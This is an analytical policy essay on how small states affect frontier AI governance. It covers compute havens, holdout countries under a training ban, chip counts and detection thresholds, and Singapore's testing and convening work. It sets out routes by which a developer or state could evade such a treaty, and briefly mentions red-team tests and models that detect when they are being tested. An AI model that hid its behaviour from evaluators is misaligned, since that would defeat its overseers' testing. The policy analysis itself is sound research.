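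The new laws helped people in Iceland, but a foreign publisher with servers there could still lose its records or its income through companies based in the United States. In December 2010 the US Justice Department obtained a court order for the Twitter records of Birgitta Jónsdóttir, the Icelandic member of parliament who had led the initiative. Her nationality and office did not protect her records, because Twitter was an American company. The same month, Visa and Mastercard cut off payments to WikiLeaks, including those through an Icelandic hosting company. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the local payment processor to restore the service.

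Iceland's plan to become a haven failed for a different reason than HavenCo's. Iceland's promises to customers were credible but covered only what happened in Iceland.

### Whether an exemption could shelter frontier training

None of these exemptions would free a developer from the main safety rules in force today. California's law applies to the developer, and the AI Act applies to whatever it sells in Europe, regardless of which law governs the servers. Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft transfer jurisdiction over content from the host to the customer's home country. The French developer would remain under French and European law, and Bahrain's duty to enforce French orders could help a French regulator preserve evidence.

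A developer might be able to use a subsidiary to avoid AI rules. Under Bahrain's law, whose law applies depends on the country where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established", and the Saudi draft uses a similar test. A developer could therefore set up a company in a country with no AI rules and have that company rent the chips. Bahrain or Saudi Arabia would first have to approve that country. The developer would also need a cloud company outside American jurisdiction, a supply of chips that the US government could not stop, and enough customers outside Europe. Few developers could meet all these conditions, or would try to while AI rules are so light.

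Inviolable premises could become a bigger problem if governments agreed to limit frontier training. A foreign government could train a model in a Saudi private hub, and Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency. The host would still notice heavy electricity use, but could not tell from that whether the chips were training a prohibited model or answering users' questions. To find out, inspectors would have to enter the hub or examine its records. A host that wanted to allow such inspections would need to provide for them in the original treaty, because adding them later would require the foreign government's consent.

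## Whether one country outside could undo an AI safety agreement

Suppose the United States, China and most other governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, or to allow them only under licence. Members could promise to let inspectors into their data centres, but a country that stayed outside would have made no commitments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise less cautious developers would carry on elsewhere. If they are right, a single permissive state could defeat the agreement.

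For that to happen, four things must be true of the same country:

1. Developers would move there, or new ones would start there.
2. They could get enough chips.
3. Other governments would fail to find the site, or would find it and let it run.
4. The resulting model would reach the frontier.

### Who would move

An established American developer could hardly escape a ban by renting a building abroad. The US government could order the company and its American staff to stop, and countries in the agreement could bar it from selling any model it built there to their citizens. No frontier developer is known to have moved to avoid a safety rule, but a ban would cost developers far more than any rule now in force.

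A new organisation is more plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A rich government could afford to hire 150 such people, if enough were willing to break their own countries' laws. But a model that nobody may sell in the United States, Europe or China would earn little, so the most likely customer is a government or group that wants to use the model for its own purposes.

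### How many chips it would take

The table shows how many H100s a training run would need to finish in 100 days if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. The power figures use a ratio of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The last row assumes that training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed | Megawatts |
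|---|---|---|---|
| Limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 |
| European threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 |
| Assumed frontier model | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 |

A country that had to smuggle its chips would struggle to get 290,000. The 917 servers in the Singapore fraud case probably held about 7,300 chips, and the central estimate for all smuggling into China in 2024 was 140,000. Still, governments do not know where every chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies that researchers can identify, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

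A country that already has the chips when it refuses to join is a bigger danger. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold the equivalent of about 175,000 H100s, enough to complete the largest run in the table in under six months. The host country would first have to take the machines from their American operators and keep them working without help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes cutting violators off from updates to their chips' built-in software as well as from new chips.

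A country outside the agreement would not need its own data centre if it could rent chips inside a member country. Members would therefore have to check their own cloud companies' customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone cannot do this.

### Finding the site and stopping it

Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Under the table's assumptions, a frontier training run would need 29 times that much power. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find a site with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. They think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

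If the agreement denies non-members any large computing cluster, members only need to find the cluster. If it lets non-members run finished models but not train new ones, members would also need access to the site or its records to tell whether the cluster is being used for training.

If a country outside the agreement began building a frontier data centre, members would probably have some time to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Training a model would add to that time.

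Whether members would act is harder to predict. Few small states could withstand a trade embargo by both the United States and China, and the drone strikes of March 2026 showed how easily an attacker can damage a data centre. But a large power may protect a country it finds useful. The UAE, for example, hosts American troops, and the United States would hesitate to punish it. A banned site is more likely to survive because a powerful ally protects its host than because nobody has detected it.

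### Reaching the frontier

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A small state could be that developer only if it first got enough chips.

How far an outside country would have to advance its AI to undo an agreement depends on what the agreement restricts. Finke notes that a limit on training compute still lets members improve their models through better data and algorithms, so an outsider would have to catch up with models that keep improving. Under a complete halt, it would only have to catch up with the models members had when they stopped.

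The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, after about three years an outsider could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by running 10,000 H100s for 100 days. A site with that many chips is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as computing needs shrink, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking newly made chips works for longer. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, though governments would find research harder to monitor than buildings.

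An outsider could get a frontier model faster by stealing its weights than by training one, and could then modify it with very little computing. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. About 30 H100s could perform that many in 100 days.

The argument that one holdout could undo an AI safety agreement fails for most small states today because they lack access to enough chips. It is much stronger for a state that already hosts a large cluster and has a powerful protector, and it will apply to more countries if training keeps getting cheaper.

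### Weakest links and best efforts

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine how much of the good the world gets. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces his classification and applies it to AI. If qᵢ is the effort of country i, three of his types can be written as:

- **Best effort:** supply = the largest qᵢ. One country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone.
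- **Total effort:** supply = the sum of all qᵢ. Every country's emissions affect the ozone layer.
- **Weakest link:** supply = the smallest qᵢ. Smallpox remained a threat until health workers had stopped it in every country, ending with Somalia in 1977.

Barrett puts nuclear non-proliferation in a further category, mutual restraint, because it requires countries to refrain from doing something.

AI safety includes several kinds of public good. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of controlling advanced AI as a best-effort good, since one successful research programme could help everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* notes that sharing the results can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Reducing AI-assisted fraud depends more on the total effort of many police forces and companies.

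Preventing a catastrophic model comes closest to a weakest-link good. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes the underlying worry that harmful decisions by a single actor may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But a country can be the weakest link only if someone there can train or obtain such a model. If n countries can, and each has an independent chance p of allowing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

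1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each country able to undo the agreement has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five such countries and 39 per cent with fifty. Chip controls help by keeping the number of such countries small, even if they don't make any government more careful.

Best effort would matter more if members' own models could defend them against an outsider's, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before an attacker could use them. Scher and colleagues doubt this would always work, and give biological weapons as a possible case where attack takes far fewer resources than defence.

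### When a small state would join

A government deciding whether to join has to compare what it would lose outside with what it could earn there. Let A be the yearly value of continued access to chips and members' markets, G the yearly payment a banned developer offers, and s the chance that the developer gets its chips and keeps the site running. The state joins if:

A > s × G

A hypothetical country has a GDP of $100 billion. Its lawful data centres bring in $300 million a year in taxes, wages and electricity profits. If it stayed outside the agreement, it would lose all of that for lack of new chips, and members' trade restrictions would cost it another $700 million, so A, its total annual loss, is $1 billion. A banned developer offers it $3 billion a year to host a site, but the government thinks the site has only a 20 per cent chance of running. The expected gain is $600 million, which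 is less than A, so the country joins. It would stay out if the chance were above one in three.

| $ billion a year | A | G | s | s × G | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | Yes |
| Compute needs fall | 1.0 | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | No |
| Outsiders can buy Chinese chips | 0.8 | 3 | 40% | 1.2 | No |
| Someone has copied the weights | 1.0 | 1 | 70% | 0.7 | Yes |

When a developer needs less compute, its site is easier to equip and hide. More countries can also compete to host the developer, so the payment assumed in the table is lower.

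Chinese chips would raise the chance that a banned site could run, and would let the host country keep some of its lawful data-centre business. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that China's investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. If China joined the agreement, it would presumably withhold its chips too, so this case matters mainly if China stays out.

In the case of copied weights, the country joins the agreement, but its joining makes little difference. Someone who needs only 30 chips has no reason to pay a government $3 billion, and could work in a rented office in a member country.

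Members could change the answer with harsher trade restrictions. If the cost of those restrictions doubled to $1.4 billion, the country would join in every row of the table. The country's own fear of the technology might also change the answer. If a running site had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that cost the host a year's GDP, the risk would reduce the value of the developer's offer by $1 billion. In the case where compute needs fall, the expected gain would then drop from $1.2 billion to $600 million, and the country would join.

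The condition works less well for a government that wants the model for itself. G is then whatever the government thinks the model is worth for its power or survival, and lost trade may not outweigh that.

### What the proposed treaties would do to outsiders

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes both an inspection agency and control of the chip supply. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. It would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met those safeguards. A country that later complied could regain access.

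Belfield argues that members would have little reason to supply chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules. The haven also could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips soon become outdated. Only a few chip-producing countries would need to participate actively in the agreement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for export-controlled nuclear goods.

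He expects the agency to start among American allies, probably without China. He also accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and training methods that use less compute, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack would use trade to put pressure on countries that have few AI chips to lose. An international body would certify each country's AI regulation, and members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries. Members might also stop exporting chips to those countries. An excluded country would lose more trade as more products came to contain AI.

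*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that members cut outsiders off from chips and cloud computing, but also reward countries for joining by sharing the benefits of frontier AI through subsidised models, computing capacity or cash. Sharing raises the value of joining without threatening anyone. O'Keefe warns, though, that a country might take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement.

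The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the harshest terms for outsiders. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. They would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would control sales of other advanced chips. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

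A member could leave this treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* justifies being stricter about the equipment than about the chips on the grounds that chips last only a few years, whereas a country that built a chip industry as a member could keep making them long after it left.

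Finke considers a milder agreement among NATO countries and China, which would limit training compute and leave some weaker countries outside. He recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider began building a large site. The 12 months' notice proposed by Scher and colleagues would give members more time to disarm a country that was leaving, but it might keep the other members bound to the agreement while an outsider caught up.

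These proposals all depend on control of chips, so another supplier would weaken them all. The United States has already built a coalition around the chip supply, Pax Silica, though not for safety. Qatar joined in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says the coalition chooses members more for their capabilities than earlier efforts did, and tends towards transactional deals. A small state can therefore already belong to a chip coalition without any agreement on how developers test their models.

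### What the nuclear and ozone treaties offered

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Article III allows members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to those countries only under safeguards.

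India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Most of these governments wanted the weapon for their own security, so losing trade was not enough to stop them. In 2008, nuclear suppliers also exempted India from their main export restrictions at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would have been, but an AI agreement with four countries outside it might fail completely if one dangerous model were enough to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

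The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply and have since received more than $4 billion from a fund that richer countries paid for. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

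Chip controls resemble the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, and O'Keefe's benefit-sharing resembles the treaty's fund. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, while a developer barred from training a stronger model has no equally good substitute to sell. A little extra CFC production also does limited damage, so the ozone treaty could still work despite some cheating.

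In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a CFC banned under the Montreal Protocol. Others later traced much of it to eastern China, inside one of the treaty's largest members rather than a small country outside it. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists found the breach by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run.

Governments have sometimes excluded from treaties what they could not verify. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because verifying a ban on them would have required intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly exempt small clusters. The exemption would be tolerable at first, but it would cover more dangerous work each year as training became cheaper.

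### Refusal or defection by the large powers

A large power could break the agreement much more easily than a small one. The United States has the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity and Epoch AI's estimate of the American share. A tenth of these could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 24 days, if the operator could link them together. The small state would need nearly six months for the same run, using every chip in the first 200 megawatts at Abu Dhabi.

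Large powers are also harder to punish. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that approves special inspections, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft lets each country gather its own intelligence and act alone against a violator. But bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would risk nuclear war, so the threat of an attack is far more credible against a small state.

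Countries may never reach such an agreement. The US executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing even within the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that getting countries to adopt controls built into chips would be harder than developing the technology, since the leading AI countries would have to accept those controls themselves. O'Keefe adds that governments might be lenient with their own leading companies for national security reasons.

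AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers a more hopeful scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that monitoring can help show that a country has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. This objection seems stronger than the worry about a small holdout, because the two largest powers could force most small states to comply, while nobody could force those two powers.

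A small state could still make a large one more likely to leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country withdraw, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this could plausibly apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A large member might then withdraw over a half-built data centre in a small state, because it was alarmed or wanted an excuse, and the agreement might end before anyone there had trained a model.

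A small state might also make withdrawal harder. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if its owner's government left the agreement. A country without a frontier developer would be a natural host because it would have no domestic developer to protect. But the host would have to be willing to seize an American or Chinese data centre, and the owner's government would have to believe the host would do it.

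## Small states as testers, conveners and voters

A country that hosts none of frontier developers' chips can still try to influence them by testing their models, bringing rival researchers and officials together, or voting in international bodies. These activities cost much less than a large data centre, so many small states could afford them. They make frontier AI safer only if they change how developers behave.

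### Singapore's testing institute

Singapore has probably done more testing than any other small state. In May 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, the country's AI safety institute (Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)). The centre does the technical work, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy and deals with other countries' institutes. The centre has had a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars (about US$38 million) since October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The grant, which also pays for research on other kinds of digital trust, is about a thousandth of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

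Singapore's institute concentrates on two weaknesses in AI testing, one of which is that a safeguard may work in English but fail in another language. In a 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. The institute reported uneven security and inadequate protection across languages.

The other concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its South Korean counterpart gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. Some agents completed a task but mishandled the data. For instance, an agent might answer a customer's question correctly but include another customer's address, which a test that scores only the answer would miss.

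Singapore also helps run joint tests with other governments. It led one on AI agents with Britain and Japan, and institutes from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia took part. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It was meant to develop shared methods, so it did not certify any model as safe.

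Singapore has published a voluntary framework on agents for companies that use AI, which advises developers to give each agent only the tools it needs. In October 2026 it added a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what it decided (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). The same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). An earlier trial tested 30 applications from 14 sectors (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026).

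These schemes mainly reach companies that build products on someone else's model. A bank in Singapore may fix its chatbot after a poor result, but the company that trained the underlying model need not do anything.

### What frontier developers have agreed to

Singapore has also approached the developers directly. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft on ways to test frontier models (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). In October its national security minister said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier companies for more transparency and cooperation (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). The next day Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore and pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models (Koh, *Anthropic to work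 with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026). The agreement also covers incident response (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, 2026).

There is no public record yet of a developer changing or delaying a model because of these agreements. Anthropic signed as it opened an office in Singapore, so it had a commercial reason to be on good terms with the government. Singapore wanted the office, which gives it a reason not to press Anthropic too hard.

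Testers without legal powers can still change what a developer does. In 2025 American government testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control a computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The testers had close access to the product, and OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed anyway. Singapore's exchanges could lead to similar fixes, particularly for failures in Asian languages that American testers are less likely to notice.

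A finding that required months of delay would be much harder to act on. Ireland's data protection regulator persuaded Meta to pause its AI training for about eleven months, but the regulator could have used legal powers if Meta had refused. Singapore has no comparable power over how a developer in San Francisco trains a model.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together AI researchers, companies and officials to agree on which safety research was most urgent. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part. A second meeting, in May 2026, drew a similar number of experts from 13 countries and led to an updated report that July.

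The 2026 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy also contributed. The list includes nobody from the US government, xAI or DeepSeek. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so no company or government made any commitments.

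The first report divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. The most urgent problems they list include models that can tell when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence. They also want better safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download, and estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

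Governments have used the Consensus as a reference but have not made it binding. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes itself as a foundation for conversations among policymakers, scientists and industry. IMDA's officials present it as a common language for Southeast Asia, where Singapore chairs the regional working group on AI governance. The group has published guides to AI governance and ethics, but these only give organisations practical advice.

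It is hard to find a developer that changed its conduct because of the Consensus. The companion report to the 2026 edition sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as recording what they do and being able to stop them. For several of these, the report describes what leading companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had each begun to confine coding agents to restricted parts of a computer. Writing such practices down may help smaller companies copy them.

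Casper and Mindermann largely accept the objection that agreement without enforcement is not enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them and stronger accountability. If so, another list of research priorities will not solve the main problem.

The meetings may still be useful because they bring American and Chinese researchers together. Developers in the two countries compete, but they lose little by sharing some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. If their governments ever negotiated limits on AI, researchers on both sides would already have discussed how to measure dangerous abilities. This benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it until such negotiations begin.

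### One vote each at the United Nations

Small states have more formal power in the UN General Assembly than anywhere else, because each of the 193 members has one vote. If every member votes, an ordinary resolution needs a simple majority of 97, and one on an important question needs a two-thirds majority of 129. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore founded in 1992, now has 108 members. They use it to exchange views and do not vote as a bloc. If they did, they could pass an ordinary resolution even if every large state opposed it, and they would need only 21 more votes to pass one on an important question. The Forum's main product on AI has been a playbook of members' experience with using and governing the technology, which Singapore and Rwanda launched in 2024.

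Small states played a prominent part in creating the UN's two new AI bodies. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the August 2025 resolution that set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia took charge of its first session. Neither body can inspect developers or give them orders. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

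| What the Assembly can do by a vote | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Recommend safety rules | Nobody |
| Create and fund a UN body | The UN itself, and members as contributors to its budget |
| Ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion | Nobody, though courts and governments may follow the opinion |
| Open negotiations on a treaty | Only the states that later join the treaty |

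Small states have used their powers to convene and to vote. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led the campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change, which the International Court of Justice delivered in 2025. The court found that states have legal duties to prevent climate harm, and campaigners can now cite the opinion in national courts. A similar opinion on AI might help someone sue a government for failing to regulate a developer, but obtaining one would take years.

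Treaties on nuclear weapons show what a majority of countries can achieve and where it fails. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it. Ireland had more success with a narrower idea, proposing in 1958 that countries agree not to spread nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of that treaty, and they wanted it to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

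On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Small states could put the framework on the UN General Assembly's agenda and supply a majority for it, but they could not bind the United States, which told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Only the Security Council can impose obligations on unwilling members, and the United States and China can veto its decisions.

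Experts surveyed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* most often named a US-China agreement as the most likely catalyst for a binding AI treaty. The Irish example fits that view. A small state can have a proposal ready years before the large powers want one, but it cannot use its votes to make them support it.

### Brokers between powers that cannot check each other

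In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the political scientist Ha-Chi Tran thinks distrust between the large powers gives some other countries more influence than their size suggests. Tran starts from the difficulty of explaining why an AI model produces a particular answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep models secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records of how a developer works. Similarly, drug regulators have long been able to approve a drug after trials even if nobody fully understands how it works.

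If the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI abilities or promises, each may value a third country whose audits it trusts. Tran calls such countries technological swing states and examines three of them:

- **South Korea** delays commitments and keeps ties with both sides. It won temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- **Singapore** works with different partners on different subjects, and designs audits and certificates that fit several countries' rules.
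- **India** tries to change what the negotiations are about. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution towards development and inclusion.

The argument holds only if the third country has enough technical skill to judge the evidence and has close ties with both powers, without depending too heavily on either. Both powers must also want an answer that they cannot get for themselves. Tran does not claim that a central position always brings leverage, and presents the three cases as a first exploration.

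These three cases give the theory only partial support. South Korea's influence comes largely from its memory chips, which neither power can easily replace, and it still worried in 2025 that Washington would revoke the waivers. A small state lacks India's size and diplomatic weight. Only Singapore is small in the sense used here, and Tran's evidence is that other organisations have adopted its frameworks. There is no example of Singapore checking a frontier model for one power on behalf of the other.

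The theory also treats two kinds of ignorance as one. Nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers, and a Singaporean auditor understands no more than an American one. A broker would instead help China learn what an American developer is doing internally, and for that it would need access that the developer would refuse to China.

India's success could be bad for safety. A country that persuades others to discuss development instead of precaution gains influence, but developers may then face less pressure to limit severe risks.

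### A neutral place for inspections

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training and asked Singapore to inspect both sides' developers. China would have to believe that Singapore would report an American violation, even though Singapore needs American chips. Most advanced chips sent to Singapore have required a US licence since November 2026.

Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that an American developer is cheating. Suppose also that inspectors always clear an honest developer, and catch and report a cheating one with probability h. If they clear the developer, the chance that it is cheating is (1 − h)/(2 − h).

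| Chance that inspectors would report a violation (h) | China's remaining suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |

If China thought that American pressure would silence the inspectors half the time, a clean report on the United States would reduce its suspicion only from 50 to 33 per cent. The United States might likewise doubt a clean report on China, because China is Singapore's largest trading partner. These two dependencies do not cancel out, because a government that feared both powers might clear both.

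Singapore could avoid much of this problem by hosting inspectors and leaving the judgements to others. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna but does not decide whether Iran has broken its promises. American and Chinese inspectors could work side by side in Singapore under an international agency, with Singapore supplying offices, visas and legal immunity.

A test site would not need many chips. Eight Nvidia B300s together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. Even 64 B300s would total 3.8 million TPP, less than a third of the level at which the November rule requires a licence for serving Chinese companies. Washington could still block the equipment, but would have little reason to if it had signed the agreement.

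The weights are a bigger obstacle, because a developer would have to send its most valuable property to a building that its rival's inspectors also use. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that if governments see AI as a decisive military advantage, they will guard their frontier systems closely, including from third countries. The developer could keep the weights at home and let inspectors question the model over a network, but the inspectors would then need proof that it was the model the developer really uses.

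Casper and Mindermann list research on hardware that could let companies or governments prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. If the hardware works, a neutral site would be more practical but also less necessary, because each power could check the proof itself. For now, Singapore could realistically host talks, an inspectorate's offices and joint tests of models already on sale. Secret models, which matter more for a treaty, would probably stay in their home countries.

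### The case for countries outside the frontier

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, could matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. They give four reasons. Developers might train powerful models in these countries, on local supercomputers or in cloud data centres. Developers also hire people there to rate models' answers, and train the models on the ratings. People in these countries can modify models that others release openly. Their governments also help to write international rules.

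Abungu and colleagues' point about data centres has held up best. When they made it, Johor had few data centres and nobody had announced the campus in Abu Dhabi. National supercomputers have mattered less. They cite India's 18 machines, but a frontier training run now needs far more computing power than such machines provide.

Supplying human raters gives a country little leverage. If one government set safety conditions for hiring raters, companies could hire elsewhere, since the work needs only a computer and an internet connection. Developers also now use AI systems and automatic checks for much of this work. Openly released models are a concern, but people can modify them in any country, so small states have more of a duty to police misuse than a means of influencing the original developer.

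Abungu and colleagues rely on past negotiations for their argument about international rules. Developing countries argued that public health mattered more than drug patents, and in 2001 the World Trade Organization (WTO) confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. This changed what companies could do, but developing countries had two advantages. They could hold up a new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted, because the WTO works by consensus, and Indian factories could make the medicines. Small states have neither advantage over frontier AI. OpenAI does not need permission to train a model from any body that small states can block, and they have no other supplier of equally good models.

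Abungu and colleagues also warn that poorer countries might come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to their development and oppose limits on it. Their votes would then weaken safety rules. A promise to share the benefits of AI could make this less likely by encouraging small states to join a treaty.

### Four futures for countries without frontier models

The study of middle powers by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil helps show when testing and convening would be most valuable. They sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and by how far the best models lead cheap or open ones, a gap they call the frontier premium. The last column of the table applies their scenarios to a small state that has testers but no chokepoint.

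| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it would mean for a small state's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | They see the best models only if the US government allows it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A good record might help the country win better access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Powerful models spread before testers can finish |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Tests of everyday applications are most useful |

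Chokepoint World is probably the most worrying for safety, and it gives these testers the least influence. Winter-Levy and colleagues see its beginnings in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The US government also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. A safety institute in Singapore could lose access to a model halfway through testing it, even if its government had signed a memorandum.

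The study's main advice is to find a chokepoint, and Chatham House recommends becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Testing is a poor candidate because the American and British institutes can do it too, and Singapore gives away its testing tool, Moonshot, as open-source software. This is good for safety because anyone can use the tool, but it means Singapore can't gain leverage by withholding it.

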